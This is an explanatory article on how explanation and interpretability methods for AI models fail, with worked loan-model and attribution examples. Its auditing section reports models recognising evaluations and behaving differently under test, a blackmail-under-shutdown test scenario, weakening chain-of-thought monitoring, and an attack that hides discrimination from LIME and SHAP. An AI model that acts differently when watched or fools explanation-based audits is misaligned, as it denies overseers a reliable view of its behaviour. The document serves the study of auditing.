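# Failure modes of explanation methods and model internals: definitions, examples and use in automated auditing

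## What does it mean for an explanation of a model to fail?

An explanation method produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. Developers use these methods to find errors and biases in their models, and people who receive a model's output use them to decide how much to rely on it. In the basic case, an explanation fails when the account does not match what produced the output. Most research starts from this mismatch, which is hard to detect. An explanation can also fail by changing with a random seed, or by leaving its reader with a false belief even though it is accurate.

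### Between input and output

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to mix and transform them. The final numbers give a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the list of numbers at one layer and one position an activation. The model's internals are its weights and the values it computes while processing the text.

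Anyone with access to the weights can print all of these numbers, but they come without labels. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and that the strategies encoded in them "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". An explanation has to discard nearly all of these computations and keep the ones that mattered.

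### Four families of explanation

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 methods for explaining models that process language. Its running example is a two-sentence film review in which the writer calls the movie great and says they love it. A model labels the review positive, and different kinds of method give different kinds of explanation for that label.

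An attribution gives each input feature, here each word, a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method is to remove a word and measure the change. If removing "great" lowered the model's probability for "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70, "great" would score 0.25. Other methods compute gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. These scores often depend on a baseline, an input chosen to represent the absence of information, such as an all-black picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore count the choice of baseline among the details that define what an attribution measures.

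Methods that read internals look at the activations instead.

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, say whether a noun is plural, from activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the model may never use it.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The features arrive unnamed. A person or another model labels each one afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe.
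- A circuit is a set of internal components with the connections between them, which researchers put forward as part of the path from input to output. For the film review, it might trace how "great" raises the probability of "positive".

A newer family of methods produces written descriptions of activations. The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who developed the method at Anthropic, acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training does not explicitly reward a description for being true to the model.

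Finally, a language model can write down its reasons. This self-explanation may follow the answer as a short justification ("the words great and love show a happy viewer") or precede it as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. It is very easy to obtain and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the model generates it token by token, like all its other text, and there is no guarantee that it describes that process. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) evaluates highlighted words, written justifications and chains of thought, and concludes that no single form is enough for every task.

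### Faithful and plausible

The usual reference for judging explanations is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece that distinguishes two qualities earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausible if it convinces people.

Neither quality guarantees the other, as Lyu and colleagues show with two absurd cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but readers would learn nothing from it. One could also ask readers how they would have decided, then present their reasons to them as the model's. They would find this explanation entirely convincing, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

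Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

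The reply is clear, and correct as arithmetic, but wrong about the model. A reader who believed it would expect mistakes on sums that need a carry and trust the rest, but an error in the model's rough estimate could also spoil a sum with no carry. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because, unlike gibberish, it gives the reader no reason to keep looking. A wrong explanation of 36 + 59 does little harm, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible and unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" there.

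An explanation that looks wrong may be valuable. Chen and colleagues imagine an image model that reports a tennis racket because there is a person in the picture, rather than because of the racket. A faithful attribution would highlight the person, which would look like a mistake but would show the developer what to fix. An odd explanation can therefore mean that the method is unfaithful or that the model is odd, and you can't tell which from the explanation alone.

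This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. If people knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. They give the same warning about experiments that measure whether people make better decisions with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because meaningful words are highlighted only when the model is right, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Sun calls this kind of helpfulness utility and treats it as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

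Researchers disagree about how strictly to judge faithfulness. For Lyu and colleagues, an unfaithful explanation is not an explanation at all. Jacovi and Goldberg think a yes-or-no standard is unworkable, because any account simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it departs from what the model does. They would rather grade faithfulness by degree. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable on only one group of inputs. The graded view seems more workable. It also means that a single documented failure is weak evidence about a method until someone measures how often and where it happens.

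### Testing without knowing the true cause

Researchers can measure faithfulness directly only by comparing an explanation with the true cause of the output, which is usually unknown. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, acknowledges that researchers cannot directly check a description of an activation because they do not know what the activation encodes.

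Matching outputs do not solve the problem either, because two models can always make the same predictions and still reason differently. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which can return identical lists through quite different steps. Yet according to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Researchers have found three ways around this difficulty.

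One way to test an explanation is to plant a known cause. In a test that Lyu and colleagues describe, researchers shuffle the labels of film reviews so that the original wording no longer predicts them, then change every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in the others. Any model that now beats chance must be using the articles, and a faithful attribution should highlight them. The same idea works for whole models. *AuditBench* (2026), for instance, evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors. But planted causes tend to be simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds them may still miss natural causes.

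Another is to compare with a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism, usually because its weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The paper describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT. Using 300 film-review sentences and a copy of BERT with random weights, a probe for sentiment reached nontrivial accuracy. If a method explains an untrained network about as well as a trained one, its explanations are poor evidence of anything the trained network learned. But this check catches only the worst cases, and the paper describes it as a low bar.

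The remaining way to test an explanation is to change something inside the model and watch the output. Šekrst and Geld call intervention the field's method of verification for most of its short history. Their main example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic saw features for Texas become active inside Claude before it answered "Austin", but it was still only a hypothesis that these features contributed to the answer. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The explanation passed a test it could have failed, because the swap should not have changed the answer if the Texas features had played no part.

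Interventions have their own problems. Deleting a word can break a sentence so badly that the model's output changes because of the broken sentence rather than the missing word. Networks also contain backup routes, so removing a real cause sometimes changes nothing. The work is also slow. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words.

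### Why auditors want explanations

An audit is a search for hidden or unwanted behavior in a model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues (2025) with the term "alignment audit", which means a systematic investigation of whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing hidden objectives its developers did not intend. The auditor can be a person or, increasingly, another AI system.

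One way to audit a model is to put it in difficult situations and record what it does, as Anthropic does before releasing a model. In one simulated scenario, Claude is given information that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with compromising information about that engineer, to test whether it resorts to blackmail. If it does not, it may be a model that would never blackmail anyone, or it may have recognized the scenario as a test, and the transcript can look the same in both cases. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a research plan from the organization Transluce, lists questions of this sort that overseers would like to answer, such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose, and whether its chain of thought determines its answer or rationalizes one already settled. Behavior alone is poor evidence on such questions, which is a reason to examine the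 model's internals.

The case has grown stronger as models have improved. Auditors have long been able to read a model's chain of thought, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that this will catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

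Auditors use explanations to look for things a model doesn't say in the transcript, so their conclusions depend on the explanations being correct. In blackmail tests that Claude passed without mentioning any suspicion, the NLA descriptions included phrases such as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions showed signs that the model knew it was being evaluated on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of conversations with ordinary users who had allowed training on their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether the descriptions were correct, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs. Instead, they rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic, and the signs of suspicion became rarer.

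Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They deny that the experiment shows that this state is a belief, since a state that tracked only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have responded to the rewriting in the same way. Their objection seems right, and it matters to auditors. A model that behaves well because it expects a test might behave differently once the strange formatting is gone, but a model that only detects the formatting won't necessarily do so.

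## What categories of failure have been defined?

In the dispute over whether Claude believed it was being tested, the possible failure is a claim that goes beyond what researchers measured. Explanations fail in other ways too, and researchers have sorted these failures into schemes that sometimes use the same word for different things. One scheme focuses on the person who receives an explanation, and another on the statistics that produced it. Both are easier to follow with an example whose true workings are known.

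### A loan model with three inputs

Imagine a model that reads a loan applicant's yearly income, number of missed payments and postcode. It computes

score = income in thousands of dollars − 10 × missed payments

and approves the loan if the score is at least 30. The model receives the postcode but gives it no weight. Dana earns $35,000 and has missed one payment, so her score is 25 and the model rejects her.

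A faithful explanation would be that the missed payment lowered her score by 10 points and her income was too low to make up for it. She would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment (a score of 35) or if her income had been $40,000 (a score of exactly 30).

### Failures of the system and failures of the user

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and divides failures into two categories. System-specific failures come from the model or the explanation method, and user-specific failures come from what the user expects or infers. The paper concludes that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the method gives a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and the user understands the explanation and uses it properly.

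Bove and colleagues' first system-specific type is the misleading explanation, which comes from a malfunctioning system. Either the model's prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and the user may accept the error without noticing it. The remaining types all assume an accurate prediction and a faithful explanation, so they advise developers to check faithfulness first.

The other system-specific explanations are contradictory, and they come in three types:

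- **Competing:** parts of the same explanation conflict. If a loan model took both yearly income and monthly salary, for instance, a method might count one in Dana's favor and the other against her.
- **Unstable:** one method gives conflicting explanations where the user expects similar ones, such as for two nearly identical applicants who received the same decision.
- **Incompatible:** different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. This often happens with LIME, which fits a simple model to the behavior around one input, and SHAP, which averages each input's effect over many combinations of the others.

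There are also three user-specific types:

- **Mismatch:** the explanation has the wrong form for the user's question. When designers held a workshop on an AI diagnosis tool, many doctors said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than the scores for each input that the tool gave them.
- **Counterintuitive:** the content contradicts what an expert already knows, so the expert may come to doubt a correct prediction.
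- **Biased inferences:** the user draws a wrong conclusion because of a cognitive bias. People tend to find longer explanations more plausible, for example, and may form an opinion from the first thing they see.

I find one step in this typology hard to accept.

Bove and colleagues count methods that compute a fixed formula, such as a gradient, as faithful by design, because they always compute what they are defined to compute. But a correct gradient only shows how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Presenting it as the reason for the output requires a further argument, and the typology has no category for explanations that lack one.

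### Failures of inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does have such a category, because it treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the model, which should give the same answers as the model to a chosen set of questions. A question might be what the model would output if someone forced one activation to a particular value. The error of an explanation *e* is

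L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(the model's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The paper distinguishes four failures.

Estimation error is a statistical failure that occurs when a different random seed, dataset or setting would have produced a different explanation, or when researchers test so many things that something looks significant by chance, as happened with the salmon.

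Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Suppose the explanation can only add a fixed number of points for each factor to a constant. The best least-squares fit gives −1 for neither factor, 1 for either factor alone and 3 for both, while the true increases are 0, 0 and 4, so it is off by one point in every case. More data would not help, because adding separate points for each factor cannot represent an effect that occurs only when both are present.

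Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest error. The paper identifies two causes. Underspecification occurs when the observations are too weak to distinguish between explanations, and mainly affects probes, attributions and SAEs. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the output, and mainly affects methods that intervene on components.

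A small example in the paper illustrates overdetermination. A network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. (In a loan model, X could be a missed payment that the network records twice.) Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer, which is the circuit with both, and leaves a tie between the other two.

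More targeted interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits. If researchers force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both. Researchers can generally address overdetermination with such interventions, and underspecification by permitting fewer kinds of explanation. In a large network, however, they don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

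The paper's final category is claim mismatch, where researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. In the paper's example, a probe can read a concept from a network's activations, and researchers report this as evidence that the network computes the concept. Experiments on networks with random weights have exposed many such mismatches.

The two schemes mostly cover different failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly excludes studies of what people understand, so it covers none of the user-specific failures. An unstable explanation in the typology of Bove and colleagues may be a case of estimation error, and incompatible explanations may be a sign of non-identifiability, but neither correspondence always holds.

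### Working definitions

An auditor needs categories that an observation can confirm. The definitions in this table draw on both schemes.

| Category | The explanation... | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | does not match what actually produced the output | An edit or intervention has a different effect from the one the explanation implies |
| Distracted | credits an input or internal signal on which the output does not depend | Changing it, alone or together with others, makes no difference to the output |
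| Omission | fails to mention an input or internal signal on which the output does depend | Changing something the explanation leaves out changes the output |
| Unstable | changes greatly under a change that should not matter | A rerun with a new random seed gives a very different explanation |
| Non-unique | is one of several incompatible explanations that fit the evidence equally well | A rival explanation does just as well on the same tests |
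| Claim mismatch | reports one measured quantity as evidence for a claim about another | The measurement comes out the same in a case where the claim is false |
| Misleading | leads its reader to a false belief, whether or not it is faithful | Readers who have seen it make wrong predictions about the model that other readers do not make |

The explanation that Dana was rejected because her income was too high names an input that matters but gets the direction wrong. Raising her income raises her score, so the explanation is unfaithful, though it isn't distracted.

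An explanation that cites the applicant's postcode is a distraction, because her score stays at 25 wherever she lives. An explanation that mentions only her income is an omission, because it leaves out her missed payment. Without the missed payment, her score would rise to 35, which is enough for approval.

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found the same division in the mathematical literature, where some measures of faithfulness check for false positives and others for false negatives. Which type of error matters more depends on the reader. A loan applicant who acts on a false positive wastes effort. A scientist using a model to look for protein interactions can rule out false positives, but could miss a discovery because of a false negative. False negatives probably also matter more to an auditor looking for hidden behavior.

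US credit law forbids both errors. Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Under its official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, these reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

As an example of an unstable explanation, suppose a method compares Dana with a small random sample of past applicants, none of whom missed a payment. With one random seed, their average income is $60,000, so the method attributes −25 points to Dana's income and −10 to her missed payment. With another seed, the average is $38,000, and the attribution to her income becomes −3 while the one to her missed payment stays at −10. Her income is the main reason in the first explanation and a minor one in the second, although neither Dana nor the model has changed.

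An explanation is non-unique if other explanations fit the same test equally well. If a network records missed payments in both A and B, as in the example above, "The network subtracted 10 points because of A" fits the circuit test perfectly, but so does the same sentence about B. The test supports the conclusion that either pathway is enough, so the failure is presenting one of them as the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

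As an example of claim mismatch, suppose the network carries Dana's postcode through its layers without using it to make its decision. A probe reads the postcode from the activations with high accuracy, and a developer reports that the model judges applicants by where they live. The accuracy measurement is correct, but it doesn't support the developer's claim, because it would be just as high whether or not the postcode affected the decision.

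Finally, an accurate explanation can mislead. Dana receives a list of contributions to her score: income +35, missed payment −10, postcode 0. All three numbers are correct. She sees the plus sign and concludes that her income was not a problem, but another $5,000 of income would have got her the loan. One could detect this misunderstanding by asking readers whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

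Here, "misleading" describes an explanation's effect on the reader. Bove and colleagues apply the word to a malfunctioning system, so their category includes faithful explanations of wrong predictions and unfaithful explanations that fool nobody. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) comes closer to the meaning used here. It counts an explanation as highly misleading if several models use it to predict another model's behavior and all of them get the prediction wrong. This happened with about 15% of explanations from two small open-weight models and about 7% of those from frontier models. The readers in this test were models, and studies of human readers raise further questions.

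### Distracted explanations and distracted models

An explanation can be correct even if it cites what seems a poor reason to refuse a loan, such as Dana's postcode. Suppose another lender's model subtracts 10 points for living in certain areas, and Dana lives in one of them. An explanation of that model's decision has to include her postcode. The model is distracted, meaning that its output depends on something irrelevant to the task.

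| | The postcode affects the decision | The postcode does not affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation credits the postcode** | Faithful on this point; the model is distracted | Distracted explanation |
| **The explanation leaves it out** | Omission, which hides a distracted model | Faithful on this point |

Similarly, if an irrelevant sentence in a prompt changed a language model's answer, a faithful explanation must name that sentence. The only way to tell the two cases in the top row apart is to change the postcode, or delete the sentence, and see whether the output changes.

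*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) similarly distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its alignment with prior knowledge. In the tennis racket example, the attribution that highlighted the person was faithful but unaligned. Bove and colleagues likewise accept that a counterintuitive explanation is not necessarily a failure.

The bottom-left cell of the table is the worst one for an auditor, because the model has a fault and the explanation doesn't reveal it. Shanklin and colleagues describe this danger in lending. The required notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, but a lender could give an innocent reason for a decision that was actually based on a protected characteristic.

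### Where the categories overlap

One explanation can belong to several categories. The developer who used a probe to conclude that the model judges applicants by postcode produced a distracted explanation through a claim mismatch. "Distracted explanation" describes the error in the result, and "claim mismatch" describes its cause. Recording both is useful because a test on the postcode would expose this error but would not stop the developer from repeating it with another probe.

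Redundancy causes a more awkward overlap, because it can make the tests for distraction and omission give wrong results. In the network that records a missed payment in both A and B, switching off either one alone changes nothing. An explanation that cites A therefore looks distracted, and leaving out B does not look like an omission. Both conclusions are wrong, but only switching off A and B together reveals that the output depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues note the same problem with a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so testing each factor separately shows no effect from either.

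Two standard tests of explanations, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can disagree completely. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes comprehensiveness as how much the output changes when researchers remove the parts an explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency as how well those parts preserve the output on their own. If input A alone preserves the output, but removing A doesn't change it, an explanation that names only A has perfect sufficiency and no comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the measures test different claims. A list of important inputs can reasonably be read as claiming either that those inputs were enough to produce the output or that the output needed them, and the list doesn't show which is meant.

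### Are instability and disagreement really failures?

An unstable explanation is sometimes an accurate account of an erratic model. For example, suppose two applicants have each missed one payment and have incomes of $39,900 and $40,000. Their scores are 29.9 and 30, so the model rejects the first because the income is too low and approves the second. The explanations are opposites even though the inputs are almost identical, and both are correct because the model has a sharp cutoff.

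Subhash and colleagues therefore separate the sensitivity of the model from the sensitivity of the explanation. A common measure of the latter, called local stability, is the largest value of

(distance between the two explanations) ÷ (distance between the two inputs)

over all inputs within a small radius of the original. Forcing this number to stay low would rule out the correct explanations of the two decisions at the cutoff. Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as stable as possible only within the limits that faithfulness allows. They also point out that explanations can be more erratic than the model. Raw gradients are often noisy even where the output hardly changes.

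The objection therefore applies only to some changes. Changing the explanation method's random seed does not change the model, so the model's behavior cannot account for a different explanation. Small changes to the input are harder to judge. If the output changes, the explanation probably should too. Even if the output stays the same, the model may have computed it differently, so one measure that Subhash and colleagues describe compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's activations.

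Whether explanations should stay similar after retraining is more contentious. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require this when a model's predictions barely change. But in an experiment reported in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), SHAP gave different explanations for several models that all had low error, sometimes ranking the inputs in a different order. Each ranking may have been right about its own model. Since models can make the same predictions for different reasons, Sengupta and colleagues' requirement seems too strong as a test of the explanation. A change after retraining is still useful to developers, because it shows that they shouldn't carry the old explanation over to the new model.

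Their stability score has a related weakness. They apply many small changes, find the average distance Δ between the original explanation and the new ones, and compute 1/(1 + Δ). A method that returned the same numbers for every applicant would get a perfect score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues intend the score to complement tests of faithfulness, and it would be a poor substitute for them.

Attribution methods can disagree about which features mattered most to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each defines importance differently,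 for example through its choice of baseline.

Dana's case supports them. She falls short mostly because of her income when compared with applicants who earn $60,000, and mostly because of her missed payment when compared with those who earn $38,000. Both statements are true, but the explanation fails if it leaves out the comparison, or if a random seed determines the comparison without anyone noticing.

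The purpose of an explanation can sometimes determine which of the questions it should answer. A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than granting it, so Shanklin and colleagues favor a comparison with applicants who only just qualified. One of the example methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B makes the same comparison.

In other cases, the purpose of an explanation doesn't settle whether it has failed. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing which reasons to give, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that uses a version of SHAP that splits joint effects between the factors involved. In the credit model where a short history and heavy credit use add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, the procedure would assign 2 to each. If past delinquency adds 3 on its own and recent credit inquiries add 2.5,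 a notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. The notice is defensible as a division of responsibility, but leaving out credit use would be a serious omission if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, because the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check that entry.

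## Why do input attributions highlight inputs the model ignores?

An attribution method scores an input by comparing the model's output with its output if that input were absent or different. But a loan model, for example, can't run without an income, so the method has to substitute another value. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to choices like this, which researchers often don't state. Some of these choices lead the method to credit inputs that have no effect on the output.

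### Three formulas

Let f be the model, x the input it received, and xᵢ one feature of that input. Gradient saliency, the simplest method, scores each feature by

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the slope of the output with respect to that feature. If the model ignores a feature, the slope is zero, so a correctly computed gradient gives it no credit. The hidden choice is to consider only tiny changes. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The curve is almost flat by then, so the gradient is only 0.034, and the input looks nearly irrelevant even though it produced the whole output. Researchers call this saturation. It leads to omissions.

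Integrated gradients avoids saturation by looking at more than one point:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from its baseline value. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.993 and the input gets full credit. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

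Attributions depend on a hidden choice, the baseline input they are measured against. For the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½. A baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs from its baseline. A feature that equals its baseline always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. If the baseline is a black image, completely black pixels score zero even if the classifier recognizes cats by their black fur.

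Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to share a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) stand for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In other words, add the features one at a time, note how much v changes when feature i arrives, and average over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders, so

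φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions, one of which is that a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the value function v. This condition doesn't rule out distracted explanations, because a feature that the model ignores can still change v, depending on how v is defined when some features are absent.

### An ignored copy

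Suppose the model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 in the input we want to explain.

Two definitions of v are common. The conditional version averages the output over all cases where the present features have the given values. The interventional version fixes the present features at those values and draws the absent features from the data separately, which breaks any link between the present and absent features.

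| Features present | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and interventional definitions differ only in the third row. The conditional definition averages the output over cases where x₂ is 1. In those cases x₁ is also 1, so the average is 1. The interventional definition draws x₁ separately, so the average is 0. The conditional score of x₂ is therefore ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5, and by symmetry x₁ also gets 0.5. The interventional scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

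The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Dana's lender gives her postcode no weight, but if incomes differ between areas, the postcode helps to predict her income and gets a conditional score. An auditor checking for discrimination could take that score as evidence against a model that never used the postcode.

Interventional values avoid this error, but they require the model's output on pairs such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which never occur. This is harmless for f = x₁ but not for g = 11x₁ − 10x₂. Since x₂ always equals x₁, g gives the same output as f on every real case, yet its interventional scores are 11 and −10. These scores correctly describe the arithmetic in g, but the difference from f only matters for inputs nobody will submit. The conditional scores are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models.

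Researchers disagree about whether to prefer conditional or interventional values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that conditional values rest on a misconception. It adds that parts of the popular SHAP software were right by accident, because the code approximated the theory's conditional averages with what were really interventional ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. Conditional values need an extra model of how the features relate to each other, while interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. The paper also notes that some researchers want to credit features with only an indirect influence.

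Interventional values seem the better default for an auditor who wants to know what a particular model does, because conditional values can't distinguish f = x₁ from f = x₂, and an audit should find that kind of difference. However, the unrealistic inputs used to compute interventional values make deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on real data but not on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and a common version of SHAP generate. The resulting explanations showed no discrimination.

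The word "interventional" also causes some confusion. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that it usually refers to interventions on the model's inputs that ignore how the features affect each other in the world. Causal Shapley values include those effects, so the scores depend on which feature causes the other, even when the model and data are the same. If x₂ causes x₁, forcing x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, and each feature gets 0.5. If x₁ causes x₂, forcing x₂ doesn't change x₁, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

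Another definition of v is how well a model predicts when it has only some of the features. *Null importance* (2026) shows that a feature can receive credit under this definition even if the full model would predict just as well without it, because the feature helps when others are missing. A score of zero also means something different under each definition, so "SHAP gave the postcode zero" is incomplete unless the researcher says which v the software used.

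### Inputs that are useful but uninformative

Some inputs look as if the model should ignore them, but it doesn't. Suppose a label is either 1 or −1, and a model receives two measurements:

x₁ = label + noise

x₂ = noise

If input x₁ is the label plus noise and input x₂ is the same noise alone, the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. By itself, x₂ contains no information about the label. Researchers call such an input a suppressor.

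If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and f = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3, and interventional Shapley values give the same scores if both inputs average zero. x₂ was not evidence for or against a positive label, though its negative score could be misread as evidence against one.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) argues against treating the model's weights, 1 and −1, as importance, because they suggest that both inputs contribute equally when the second contains only noise for the model to subtract. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a definition under which a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Many methods fail this standard, and *Explainable AI needs formalization*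 (2024) lists gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both conditional and interventional SHAP among those that credit suppressors, such as the noise input in this example.

But the model does depend on x₂. Setting x₂ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 4, so leaving it out of the explanation would be an omission. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the label. The scores for x₂ are faithful in the first sense, but presenting them as evidence of the second is a claim mismatch.

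When an attribution highlights something suspicious, the model may be relying on it or correcting for it. For example, an image classifier's attributions might highlight a watermark. If the watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class, the classifier may have learned to recognize the watermark instead of the object, in which case it will probably fail on pictures without watermarks. If the watermark appears equally often on every class and partly covers the object, the classifier may have learned to subtract it, which is sensible. The attribution can look the same in both cases, but counting how often the watermark appears with each label would help to tell them apart.

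### Randomization tests for saliency maps

The examples so far have only two inputs and known formulas. For an image classifier, researchers usually display an attribution as a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels have higher scores. Until 2018 they judged these maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

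The first test randomizes the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then those of the next layer, and so on down to the input, making a new map at each stage. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the others intact. The randomized network serves as a null model, so its map should differ from the original map.

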